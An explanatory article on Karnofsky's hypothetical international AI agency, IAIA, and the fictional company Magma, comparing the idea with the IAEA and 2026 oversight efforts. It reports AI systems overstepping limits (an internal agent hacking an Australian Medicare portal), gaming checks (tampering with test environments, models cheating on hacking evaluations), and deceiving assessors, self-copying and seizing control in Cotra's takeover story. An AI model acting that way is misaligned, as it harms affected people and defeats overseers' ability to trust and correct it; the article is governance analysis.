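# IAIA: the international AI agency in Holden Karnofsky's nearcast scenarios

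## The scenario: an AI company close to transformative AI

IAIA, the International AI Agency, is a hypothetical organisation that would track the projects closest to building transformative AI and act against the dangerous ones. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world radically, for example by automating scientific and technological research. IAIA comes from Holden Karnofsky's post *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), which is about what the agency and a fictional AI company should do when such AI is less than a year away. The agency's name is inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

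Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, the series to which the post belongs, he explains that he thought advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, but he could say little about which actions would help. Many actions that help under one theory of how events will go do harm under another. For example, someone who mainly fears AI escaping human control wants developers to slow down, while someone who mainly fears the wrong company or country developing advanced AI first wants the right one to hurry.

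### Nearcasting

Karnofsky approached the problem by nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. For these posts, that is the world of 2022. The word imitates "nowcasting", as in FiveThirtyEight's Now-Cast, which estimated who would win an election if it were held that day. That is easier than predicting who will win the actual election. Karnofsky thought it somewhat far-fetched to imagine transformative AI arriving immediately, so he assumed it would arrive soon, through roughly the methods AI companies already used.

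A future close to the present is easier to picture in detail, and a plan for it can be a starting point for asking how the real future is likely to differ and what that would change. The sooner transformative AI comes, the better a nearcast's assumptions will fit and the less time people will have to think once events begin, so thinking in advance is most valuable if it comes soon. People can also repeat the exercise every few years, asking what to do if transformative AI is just around the corner, and perhaps learn from how their answers change. Karnofsky suspected that they might learn more this way than by endlessly refining a plan for AI thirty years away, though he would not go so far as to call this a "good" feedback loop.

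Karnofsky's larger reservation was that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most of humanity's impressive knowledge rests on observation and experiment. He therefore expected a nearcast to be far less trustworthy than good natural science, and to look silly in some respects afterwards. He went ahead because even a little clarity would be worth a lot, and because he found the poor record of past futurists inconclusive (they did not, for instance, follow the modern practice of attaching probabilities to predictions). It is important to distinguish the robust features of a scenario from the incidental ones. One can predict that the average global temperature will rise over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next month. Similarly, the need for somebody to watch AI developers looks more robust than any particular agency,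 and in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* Karnofsky calls IAIA "a bit more speculative" than Magma, the company in his story.

One reader objected that the name "nearcasting" sounds like nowcasting, which has a record of success and decent feedback in elections and meteorology, when it is a quite different kind of analysis with poor feedback. The reader was especially uneasy about later posts using the word without explaining it, and suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection to the word seems fair, since writing a second nearcast doesn't test the first the way an election tests a poll. It shows only that the writer has changed their mind. But Karnofsky had already conceded most of this about the method, and none of it is a reason not to ask the question. Another reader accepted the approach but wanted it to be more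 disciplined, with explicit assumptions and a running record of arguments and rebuttals.

### Magma

The fictional company Magma predates IAIA. Ajeya Cotra invented it in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* for a story about how AI might come to overthrow humanity. Magma trains a single model, Alex, by a method Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Alex attempts tasks such as writing software, playing games, forecasting and writing novels. People and automatic measures score the results, and training pushes Alex towards whatever scores well. In Karnofsky's simplified version, the developers give the AI a thumbs up whenever they approve of what it has done, and they repeat this until it is very good at earning a thumbs up on almost anything.

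Alex behaves well in the laboratory because it understands how its training works and appearing safe earns reward. However, it deceives the human assessors when doing so would earn more. Magma then releases many copies of Alex to do research. As the copies transform the world, people lose track of what the copies are doing, and seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to achieve its goal, whether that is reward or something else.

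The story makes three simplifying assumptions: that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, that this method of training keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to see clearly what would happen without special effort, not because she believed them, and she left it to her colleague Karnofsky to relax them. His Magma is therefore a careful company that is trying to do right by humanity. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* also uses the name for a responsible AI developer.

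Karnofsky keeps Cotra's training method and specifies the circumstances around it. Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can build transformative AI within a year, and they have not already built it without noticing. They can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety reasons without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one during that time. Magma could have this lead because it is well ahead in money, algorithms or talent, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. Karnofsky assumes the lead without trying to prove it. The scenario can last longer than two years, because the lead covers only the time before anyone else can deploy something comparable to Magma's *first* transformative systems, and Magma spends much of the scenario trying to stay ahead.

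The rest of the world has changed little. Developers still use deep learning and still know little about what goes on inside a model. AI may have many new commercial uses and a substantial effect on the economy, but it does not yet fully automate research. Economic growth has not passed 30 per cent a year (very roughly ten times the rate when Karnofsky wrote), and nobody can use AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

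These conditions imply a very fast transition, or "fast takeoff". If the world still looks like 2022 less than a year before transformative AI, the automation of research and the explosive growth must all come afterwards. They come quickly because a model that can do the work of a top scientist can run in many copies at once. Cotra describes decades of innovation happening in months. Karnofsky identifies this speed as a key way in which reality is likely to differ from his scenario. He expected a transition much faster than most people imagine, but not quite this fast. Cotra also did not think her version was the most likely. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and years of continuous training with no real distinction between the laboratory and release.

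One reason to keep this simplification is that a single decision about one very powerful system is easier to think through than the twentieth decision in a year about whether to release something slightly more capable, and slightly more dangerous, than what is already on the market. The drawback for anyone interested in IAIA is that the scenario seems to require the agency to be competent before its first important case, whereas in a gradual transition it could learn from many small ones.

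### Two problems and two risks

Karnofsky distinguishes the alignment problem from the deployment problem. The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that behave as their developers intend, and so avoid a world run by misaligned AI, which pursues goals they did not intend. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022) gives the example of an AI that writes computer programs. A person describes a program, the AI writes the code, and the AI is rewarded if the code does well on tests and with human judges. The AI might write code that seems to work but also tampers with the development environment to make the program appear to perform better than it does. The reward reinforces the tampering if nobody notices it, while penalising the tampering may only teach the AI to do it where nobody will look.

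Karnofsky thought the outcome was very uncertain, and had little sympathy for estimates of the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario that were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. He also disliked the phrase "solving the alignment problem" because it implies that this happens once, when a method that works for one system may fail for a more capable successor.

The deployment problem is when and how to build and release powerful AI while uncertain how safe it is and how close others are to releasing their own. Suppose Magma's newest system has passed every test the company could devise, but some engineers still suspect it is hiding something, and a less careful competitor is perhaps nine months behind. Magma can release the system now, test it for another six months, or wait longer. Better engineering would help, but the right choice also depends on what the competitor has and will do.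 In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) compares the situation to a race in which everyone wants to be ahead, anyone who moves too quickly may set off a mine, and a single mine could endanger all the racers.

If Magma acts, it faces action risk, the risk that the company itself causes the catastrophe. In Karnofsky's example, Magma trains a set of extremely powerful AI systems and puts them to work making money or curing cancer, unaware that training has given them some other goal. Perhaps using only internet access, the systems exploit security holes, copy themselves until their effective population rivals the human one, and manipulate people into helping them.

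Inaction risk is the danger that comes from Magma holding back. If Magma's leaders refuse to build anything capable of causing an existential catastrophe and another company or coalition then builds it, that developer may well be less careful than Magma, since it was willing to go ahead when Magma was not. Delay gives Magma time for testing, which lowers action risk, but once Magma's lead runs out, every further month adds to inaction risk.

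### Why Magma might want an outside body

Karnofsky sets Magma the top-level goal of avoiding a catastrophe from its own systems and lowering the odds that less cautious actors cause one. To reduce the risk from other actors, Magma could use its aligned systems to find and patch security holes before misaligned ones exploit them, provide tools that help companies and governments spot dangerous activity, and share its safety methods with competitors.

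For other items on his list, Magma needs a partner. AI might help design ways for developers to monitor one another without giving up trade secrets, but someone the rivals trust has to run the monitoring. AI might also help detect and stop dangerous deployments around the world, but a private company has no authority to make rules for its competitors, let alone for foreign states. Here Karnofsky has Magma work with "some appropriate government or multilateral governance mechanism", ideally one that already has a regulatory framework.

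Magma's own interests also make its advice harder to trust, though this argument is partly inference. When Magma urges its competitors to slow down, it protects its lead as well as everyone's safety, and the competitors cannot easily tell which motive is behind the advice. Karnofsky comes close to this point in a footnote to *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. He wants a high bar for releasing a risky system on the grounds that others are about to release riskier ones, since any actor may be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if it acts first. A body with no AI of its own to sell has less reason for this bias, and Karnofsky's definition of IAIA reserves for it the jobs in which a central and neutral party is especially useful.

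How much power such a body would need depends on why companies race. A commenter on the post doubted that the pressure to race is as strong as people often suppose, arguing that the leading companies do not know what they would do with great power in the long run, let alone that they would use it better than their rivals. Other motives for racing seemed to the commenter more psychological than strategic, and small incentives might outweigh them. If so, a trusted go-between could achieve a lot with little formal authority. But the commenter granted that a company that sees no safety problem will not slow down for safety, and a go-between could achieve little with such a company.

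### The posts of 2022

Cotra's story came first, and Karnofsky recommended it to his readers as the foundation for the rest. He opened his own series on 25 August 2022 with a post that defines nearcasting and sets out the scenario's conditions. He first mentions IAIA in a parenthesis near the end of that post, as "a hypothetical agency" whose use of aligned AI he would discuss later. On 29 August he published *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, which covers Magma's technical options and does not mention IAIA by name.

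*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, published on 21 September, gave the agency its full introduction, as the second main actor alongside Magma. Karnofsky had cross-posted the two August pieces to the Effective Altruism Forum, but not this one. A reader who thought it among the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum was surprised by the omission and posted excerpts. On 22 December, Karnofsky published *Racing through a minefield*, a shorter and more general account of the deployment problem, on his blog Cold Takes.

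## What IAIA is and what it does

Karnofsky defines IAIA as an organization that tracks projects to build transformative AI, acts to "censure or shut down dangerous ones", and does other jobs better suited to a central, neutral body than to an AI company. It "could range from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed international agency", and much of what it can do depends on which form it takes.

### From nonprofit to treaty agency

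As a nonprofit, IAIA can inspect an AI company only if the company cooperates. It can talk to the company's leaders, issue public statements and endorse developers with good safety practices. An endorsement might help a company hire talented people, and Karnofsky imagines large suppliers of computing power favouring endorsed companies. IAIA can also recommend that a government penalise or close a company that refuses audits or neglects safety, but the government decides whether to do so.

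IAIA can insist on access if a law or treaty backs it, and may be able to order the penalty or closure itself. In an emergency, a nonprofit could only recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI projects. A stronger agency might be able to authorise or require them to do so. Authorisation would presumably give willing governments legal cover.

Some of IAIA's work needs little formal power, such as looking for deals that would benefit particular companies or governments, and for technology that would make those deals possible. For example, AI chips could have features that let outsiders monitor how heavily the owner is using them, or switch them off in some circumstances. Rivals could then give one another access to these features. Karnofsky likens this to the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed observation flights over one another's territory.

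### Informal legitimacy

Karnofsky says in a footnote that most of his analysis assumes a flexible IAIA, with no formal scheme that requires or entitles it to respond to specified events with specified actions. Under such a scheme, for example, a company that trained a model above a certain size without passing a certain test would automatically have to stop. IAIA's central tool is "informal legitimacy". It has attracted leading experts, it argues its recommendations well, and governments commonly think they should follow them by default.

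Law can still make the agency more effective. For example, Karnofsky suggests that the US Congress could authorise the executive branch in advance to act on IAIA's formal recommendations. The president could then respond to a warning from the agency without waiting for Congress to pass a new law, which would matter if Magma's lead were only six months.

Karnofsky does not argue for this choice at length, but there are plausible reasons for it. A rule that lawmakers write before anyone has seen transformative AI may pick out the wrong systems, and developers can learn to only just comply with it. But relying on judgement makes it harder for developers to predict what the agency will object to, and the agency could lose much of its influence after a single bad false alarm.

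This kind of legitimacy also takes time to build. Karnofsky thought in 2022 that work towards something like IAIA should arguably have started already, although he opposed pushing for an actual regulator at that point. He wanted people to work out how to monitor AI projects around the world and how to tell how dangerous a system is. He also wanted some of them to gain experience in collecting information from several AI companies and turning it into advice, ideally while earning the trust of both companies and governments.

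### The powers of the real IAEA

The IAEA, which inspired IAIA's name, has much more formal powers. Its Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, and to anyone whose job involves it. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards, its term for these checks, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

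However, this access depends on consent. Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that a country that joins the IAEA accepts inspections only if it also concludes a separate agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges members without nuclear weapons to do this for all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Even then, routine inspections reach only agreed points within a facility, although special inspections can go further. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation. They have volunteered some or all of their civil facilities, from which the IAEA chooses what to inspect, and they can withdraw facilities and material by giving notice. If IAIA copied this arrangement, it would have the least power to inspect the countries with the most advanced AI, which it would most need to watch.

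When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the IAEA's director general, who informs its Board of Governors. The Board calls on the country to remedy the breach and reports it to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the country still does not comply, the IAEA can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend the country's membership rights. Any stronger action is up to the Security Council or individual governments. These procedures leave more room for judgement than they seem to because, as Rockwood points out, "non-compliance" has no formal definition and inspectors are more likely to find cause for concern than a clear violation.

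Iran's case shows the limits of a legal right to inspect without enforcement. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with IAEA inspectors. The agency's director general replied that a national law cannot create obligations for the IAEA and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA, 2025). *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that he was still calling access "Iran's legal obligation" in October 2026. The following month, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since the strikes.

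The IAEA therefore depends on governments to act on its findings, much as IAIA would. But under the safeguards agreement, refusing inspectors is a breach of a treaty, so other governments have definite grounds to object. If an AI company turned away a nonprofit IAIA, IAIA would first have to persuade governments that the refusal mattered. It would also have to deal with companies directly, whereas the IAEA deals with states. If a private operator refuses to admit IAEA inspectors, its government must get them in and is in breach if it fails.

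### Before safe transformative AI

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases, though he expects the boundaries to be fuzzy. In the first, nobody has an AI system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma either has not built a transformative system yet or does not trust the one it has. Its main task is alignment, but it also needs strong security to stop hackers from stealing its models and to contain models that may be misaligned.

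Magma also looks for deals with other developers, which could range from sharing some information to a full merger. A competitor that owns shares in Magma has less reason to race it. Karnofsky expected these deals to become easier once Magma was clearly in the lead, because in 2022 companies seemed to him to disagree radically about which of them would matter most in the end.

IAIA monitors the field. Ideally, it knows the state of every major project, how close each is to transformative or otherwise highly dangerous AI, and what alignment measures and safety tests each developer uses. It also watches for AI that merely speeds up AI research, because that could lead to transformative AI.

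After the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, as Rockwood recounts, the IAEA's Board affirmed in 1992 that nuclear inspectors must verify that a country's declarations are complete as well as correct. Checking for completeness would be especially hard for a voluntary IAIA, because the developers who agree to monitoring may be the ones who least need it.

The agency uses what it learns to get other projects to behave like Magma. It presses them to take adequate safety measures and to protect their models from theft. It also spreads what Karnofsky calls public goods, meaning information and help that lower the risk no matter who receives them. Magma might demonstrate that an AI system exploits security holes or manipulates its supervisors, or report that a system did not do this even though some people expected it to. IAIA can combine such findings with lessons from other companies,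 share them and run training courses.

#### Selective information sharing

Because some of what Magma and IAIA learn is unsafe to pass on, Karnofsky proposes selective information sharing, in which some information goes to everyone, some only to cautious actors and some to nobody. Magma should keep the weights of a powerful but misaligned model (the numbers learned in training, which are in effect the model itself) away from incautious actors, who could deploy it with little further effort. It can much more freely share advice about where misalignment tends to come from or which security holes an AI might exploit, because even an incautious company might use that advice to change its training and patch the holes.

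Sharing knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI is difficult because it overlaps with knowledge of how to build powerful AI. Similarly, evidence about the size of the risk is often also evidence about how capable AI has become. If Magma shows that its newest model can fool expert assessors, a careful competitor may do more testing, but a careless one may conclude that success is close and hurry. Karnofsky suggests that Magma and IAIA decide case by case what to disclose, and sometimes tell cautious developers things they do not tell the public.

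To prepare for this, Karnofsky wanted AI companies to start building very strong information security, as well as legal arrangements that let them confide in trusted parties, including competitors. They would also need internal rules for holding back new capabilities, especially ones that might create hype and draw incautious actors into the field.

Karnofsky leaves open how Magma and IAIA should decide who counts as cautious. That seems a serious gap, because a place on the agency's list of trusted developers would be commercially valuable and companies would compete for it. The IAEA's Statute bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets they learn through their work, and an agency that audits competing AI companies would need the same rule. But the IAEA also has a duty to encourage its members to exchange information about the peaceful uses of atomic energy. An AI agency with a similar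 duty could end up helping incautious developers catch up.

### Once Magma has aligned systems

Once Magma can be confident that some of its systems are both very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it can use them to help with its earlier work, which continues because other developers may still release something far less safe. Magma can use its AI to patch security holes and can also offer ordinary commercial products. If aligned AI already does much of the profitable work in the economy, it will be harder for misaligned systems and their makers to earn money and gain power.

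IAIA can use the new technology to track dangerous projects and enforce agreements, such as a rule against developing AI above a certain capability level without passing certain safety tests. With enough authority, it could also require governments and companies to accept security audits, or to let "monitor AIs" watch for misaligned systems and perhaps obstruct them. Karnofsky admits the details of this could be hard to work out. Magma might also build advisory systems to help both organisations think about where the next dangers will come from, or what terms AI companies should merge on.

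Karnofsky also suggests an alignment standard that becomes stricter as research advances. A system above a given capability level would have to do at least as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best techniques available from Magma or anyone else. Each improvement by Magma would then raise the requirement for its competitors. This seems fair only if Magma shares its techniques, as Karnofsky intends.

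Access to safe AI could also be a reward for cooperation. Magma's products might go only to countries that let IAIA monitor AI projects on their territory and, if necessary, shut them down. Similarly, members of the nuclear treaty may supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards will cover that material, as Rockwood describes. Access to Magma's AI would presumably lose its appeal for any country that could build a comparable system itself, so IAIA's bargaining power would depend partly on Magma's lead.

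Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers can keep such a lead by releasing powerful systems first, attracting money and users because people regard the systems as safe, and using them to build better ones. He says this might fail if alignment methods that work on one generation of AI don't work on the next, or if less cautious developers invest more. Attack may also be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even if safe systems had several times their resources. Magma and IAIA would then have to find a way to stop almost every dangerous deployment.

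Aligned AI can also do harm by obeying the wrong person. Karnofsky discusses this only briefly because he thought people had explored it much less than misalignment. IAIA, or a separate agency, could develop rules against selling advanced AI in especially dangerous settings and set standards for what the systems should refuse to do. What a system agrees to do might depend on the user, just as the weapons a person can buy may depend on a background check or a military role. It is not obvious which requests a system should refuse. For example, clean energy research could be relevant to weapons, but an AI that refused to help with any of it would give up a large benefit.

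### Once the risk of misalignment is low

If all this succeeds, the risk of anyone deploying catastrophically misaligned AI eventually becomes small. By then the world may be very unfamiliar. AI systems may have helped build several generations of more powerful successors, and many groups may be using them. IAIA's original job would be largely finished, although someone would presumably have to keep watching for new dangers.

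The main remaining risk is that some individuals or governments may use advanced technology to seize power and make a bad form of rule permanent. If several groups have a credible chance of dominating the world, Karnofsky suggests that IAIA might try to broker a peaceful and enforceable compromise, perhaps with different groups governing different parts of the world. It could do so only if its mandate covered more than misalignment. Magma, as a private company, might instead help a coalition it considers beneficial to become dominant. Karnofsky does not discuss how this could bring the two into conflict, but an agency trying to broker a settlement could hardly remain a close partner of a company that had taken sides.

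The world might also stay much as it is, with several powerful governments mostly respecting one another's borders. Karnofsky gives IAIA no particular task in that case. He thinks people working with AI should then aim to make humans more capable and more inclined to care about the good of all beings. He generally leaves reforming governments to the world as a whole rather than to Magma or its AI.

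### Drastic measures

Before the risk has fallen that far, Magma or IAIA may believe that someone is about to deploy a catastrophic system and that none of the measures described so far will prevent it. IAIA might then call on governments around the world to suppress the development or deployment of AI. Karnofsky cites as precedents government action against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and against chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer.

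Karnofsky would allow "any means necessary", including cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention. If AI had already produced advanced surveillance, weapons or methods of persuasion, governments could use those too. Magma could make the same appeal, though presumably with less influence than an effective IAIA.

Such a warning could backfire, because a government that learns a rival is close to extremely powerful AI may decide to deploy its own first. Karnofsky therefore thinks that whoever delivers the warning should know how the government is likely to react, ideally from having worked with it for a long time.

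As what Karnofsky calls "a true last resort", Magma and IAIA might support deploying a system that has a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned if other developers are about to deploy systems that are even more likely to be. They would be accepting a large action risk to avoid a larger inaction risk.

#### A worked example

Karnofsky gives no figures for this choice. The ones below are invented, purely to illustrate how an agency could change it.

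Suppose that Magma's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the company deploys it now, and that a successful deployment would remove all danger from rivals. If Magma waits, it can reduce its own risk to 5 per cent. But there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival deploys during the wait, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival's system is catastrophic. Assume also that Magma's system adds no further risk if the rival goes first. The total risk of waiting is then:

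(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.225, or 22.5 per cent

Deploying immediately looks slightly better, even though Magma's system is four times as dangerous now as it would be later. Now suppose that IAIA, through monitoring and pressure, cuts the chance of the rival deploying to 10 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.4) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.085, or 8.5 per cent

Waiting is now much safer than deploying. The agency could be less effective than this and waiting would still be the better choice, as long as the rival's chance of deploying was below about 43 per cent. IAIA could also help by making the rival's system safer. If the rival remained just as likely to deploy but its system had only a 20 per cent chance of being catastrophic, the risk of waiting would be 12.5 per cent.

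The case for deploying early depends heavily on the assumption that success removes all danger from rivals. If success only halves the rival's chance of deploying, to 25 per cent, and doesn't make the rival's system safer, the total risk of deploying now is 28 per cent, and Magma should wait even without an agency.

The result also depends on Magma's estimate of the chance that its rival's system is catastrophic. If the true chance is 30 per cent rather than 40, waiting carries a 17.5 per cent risk and is again the better choice. A company could easily overestimate a competitor's recklessness by that much, which supports Karnofsky's view that the bar for deploying a risky system first should be high. An agency that had inspected both projects could give Magma a better estimate.

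## What the agency assumes, and how the assumptions hold up

In the worked example, IAIA made waiting the safer choice, but only because it already existed, could see the rival's project and could persuade the rival to hold back. Karnofsky largely assumes that these conditions hold, and also that Magma and IAIA trust each other, that they can tell careful developers from careless ones, and that Magma has a lead of 6 to 24 months.

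### The agency exists in time

A nearcast changes as little as possible about the present world, but this one adds an organisation that had no close counterpart in 2022. IAIA would need experts, money and the trust of competing companies and governments, and it could hardly acquire them all before Magma lost its lead. Karnofsky concedes that IAIA is "unlike actors that exist today" and proposes preparing early. He expects a policy to be much easier to adopt if people have already analysed its pros and cons and worked out the details, and if governments and think tanks employ experts who can advise on it.

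One reader told Karnofsky they had no hope that the world could manage competent global monitoring, or even get around its own antitrust laws so that AI developers could avoid a race. The reader hoped that new institutions, such as prediction markets, might make society wiser. Karnofsky agreed that this was a good goal but worried that AI would arrive before the reforms had any effect. He preferred to work out specific measures against the biggest risks first, and then ask which institutional changes would help. The same worry applies to IAIA, which might also come too late.

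The closest thing to IAIA in 2026 is probably Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within a government ministry. It has worked with CAISI, its American counterpart, to assess how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 can hack. It has also tried to defeat the internal monitors AI companies use to watch their own models. Its access to models seems to have improved. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a parliamentary committee found some developers had not let the Institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November. By August 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*, the minister for AI was calling Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and saying only the United States had the same.

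But the Institute cannot order a company to do anything. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records that when a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the Institute would gain binding powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The minister told reporters in 2026 that he would consider a law requiring testing before release if one proved necessary.

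Britain also wants an international agreement. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four parts:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
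- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Institute is to publish proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. The plan does not name an international body to do the checking. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, agreement will also be hard to reach because Britain has little time to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

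Some of the expertise that Karnofsky said in 2022 he wanted people to build therefore exists, but it belongs to individual governments and depends on voluntary access. If transformative AI arrived in the next year, the world would have something like the weakest version of IAIA, and rivals such as China might not regard it as neutral.

### Magma and IAIA are good actors and trust each other

Karnofsky assumes that Magma, the AI company, and IAIA both do what they can for humanity, "in actuality, not just in intention", and that each believes this of the other. He calls the setup relatively rosy and defends it as a way to bring out many possible strategies. If the trust fails, he expects Magma to be wary of IAIA and to rely where necessary on measures that do not need IAIA's cooperation, while IAIA may treat Magma as an adversary.

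But an agency is most useful when outsiders cannot take a company's good intentions for granted. Even an honest IAIA could become too close to Magma. It would depend on the company for its best evidence, alignment methods and eventually monitoring tools, so it would have a lot to lose by censuring Magma. Karnofsky does not discuss this problem, and a treaty would not obviously remove it.

Relations between AI companies and governments in 2026 fall well short of what Karnofsky assumes, though they are not openly hostile. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of other AI companies appealed to the United Nations to regulate AI. The next day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he had told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report a breach of a government website, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The assumption of goodness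 "in actuality" leaves out an ordinary kind of failure, in which a company's leaders sincerely want oversight but the company handles a particular case badly.

### Dangerous projects can be seen

The Australian case also shows how little a government may see. On 19 June 2026, local time, an internal OpenAI agent hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed:

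| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency uses for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

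Australian security agencies had not detected the breach themselves. According to Fortune, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, more than three months after the event.

The harm was small, since the portal held aggregate data and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. An agency could fix only some of the causes of the delays. A duty to report incidents quickly might have removed most of the month between OpenAI's record and its email, and a proper contact point would have saved several more days. Neither would have helped during the weeks before OpenAI found the breach in its logs. The victim at least had a chance of noticing this attack because it was on the victim's own computer, whereas a dangerous training run inside a company's data centre may leave no trace outside it.

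Karnofsky accepts that monitoring could raise major political, logistical and technological problems, but he leaves them for IAIA to work on. Haydn Belfield, who wrote in 2022 about how states might respond to a rival's AI project, gives reasons to take these problems seriously. Intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated rivals' weapons programmes. The Soviet atomic bomb came sooner than the United States expected, and the West missed the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s, but the United States overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. A state could also hide an AI project in data centres that run many other systems. For IAIA, a false alarm could be as harmful as a missed project, because it might start the race that the agency exists to prevent.

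Belfield suggests monitoring computing power and people. Inspectors could track how many AI chips a country has, makes and imports, visit data centres, install sensors and look from the air for the heat of large facilities. They could also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, since whistleblowers revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme when other methods had failed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways for states to check compliance with rules on large AI projects. These include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Using several methods at once would make cheating harder, but much of the technology still had to be built or thoroughly tested.

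Knowing who owns every chip would not tell IAIA how dangerous a model is, and judging that may be harder than finding the projects. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a score may not reflect a model's real ability. According to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), the institute has also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

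### Cautious actors can be told from incautious ones

Selective information sharing requires someone to decide which developers are careful enough to receive sensitive findings, and Karnofsky does not say who would decide. He suggests only that AI companies start learning now which competitors and governments they could trust.

OpenAI would be hard to classify, because two assessors could disagree about whether it is cautious while using the same facts. It searched an enormous number of old runs for misbehaviour, found the Medicare breach and gave Australia details of the weakness its agent had exploited. But it had also run an agent without the usual safeguards, taken weeks to find out what the agent had done and then sent the news to a generic address. Agreed criteria would help, but experts at a meeting in May 2026 were still trying to develop a basic framework for outside access to leading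 models. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that there was no shared working definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards.

Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann raise a different difficulty in their detailed response to Karnofsky's nearcast. A cautious company may not have the safest system available, because alignment depends partly on luck. The company might, for example, have bet on the wrong line of research.

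They illustrate this with a toy model of two companies. The first spends 1 unit of resources on alignment and the second spends 0.75. Each system's degree of alignment falls within 0.5 of its developer's spending, and the value of the future is the square of the degree of alignment of the system relied on. The expected value of relying on the second company's system is the average of x² between 0.25 and 1.25, or about 0.65. If the first company runs a test that halves its uncertainty about its own system, and its new central estimate is below about 0.8, it should prefer its competitor's system. Lifland and Siegmann put the chance of this at 30 per cent, but the figure depends on the test. If the test showed only whether the system was in the upper or lower half of its range, the chance would be 50 per cent.

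They therefore propose that Magma help trusted competitors align their systems, and that the leading companies agree to deploy the most aligned system together, whoever built it. They think Karnofsky would probably not object. IAIA would be a natural choice to compare the companies' test results, since rivals would need someone neutral to do it. The agency would then shift some of its attention from judging companies to judging systems. But Magma would still have to decide whom to trust with its methods, so the original problem would remain.

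### The leader has 6 to 24 months

Lifland and Siegmann suggest that Magma might be unlikely to have the 6 to 24 months Karnofsky assumes. It could have more than two years if AI companies can cooperate, or less than six months if they compete so hard that they resort to industrial espionage. They guess that helping competitors and reaching an agreement, as they propose, would take 1 to 36 months even in the best 0.5 to 10 per cent of scenarios.

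The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 offers some evidence that followers lag behind. The AI Security Institute reported that the model was worse at hacking than the leading American models whose developers keep the weights private.

This result does not measure Magma's lead, because it covers only one kind of ability and compares a Chinese model with American ones. The leading company's nearest competitor may be another American developer only weeks behind. A follower can also match a leader's test scores without being able to make the next advance first. If AI starts speeding up AI research, a three-month lead could mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now.

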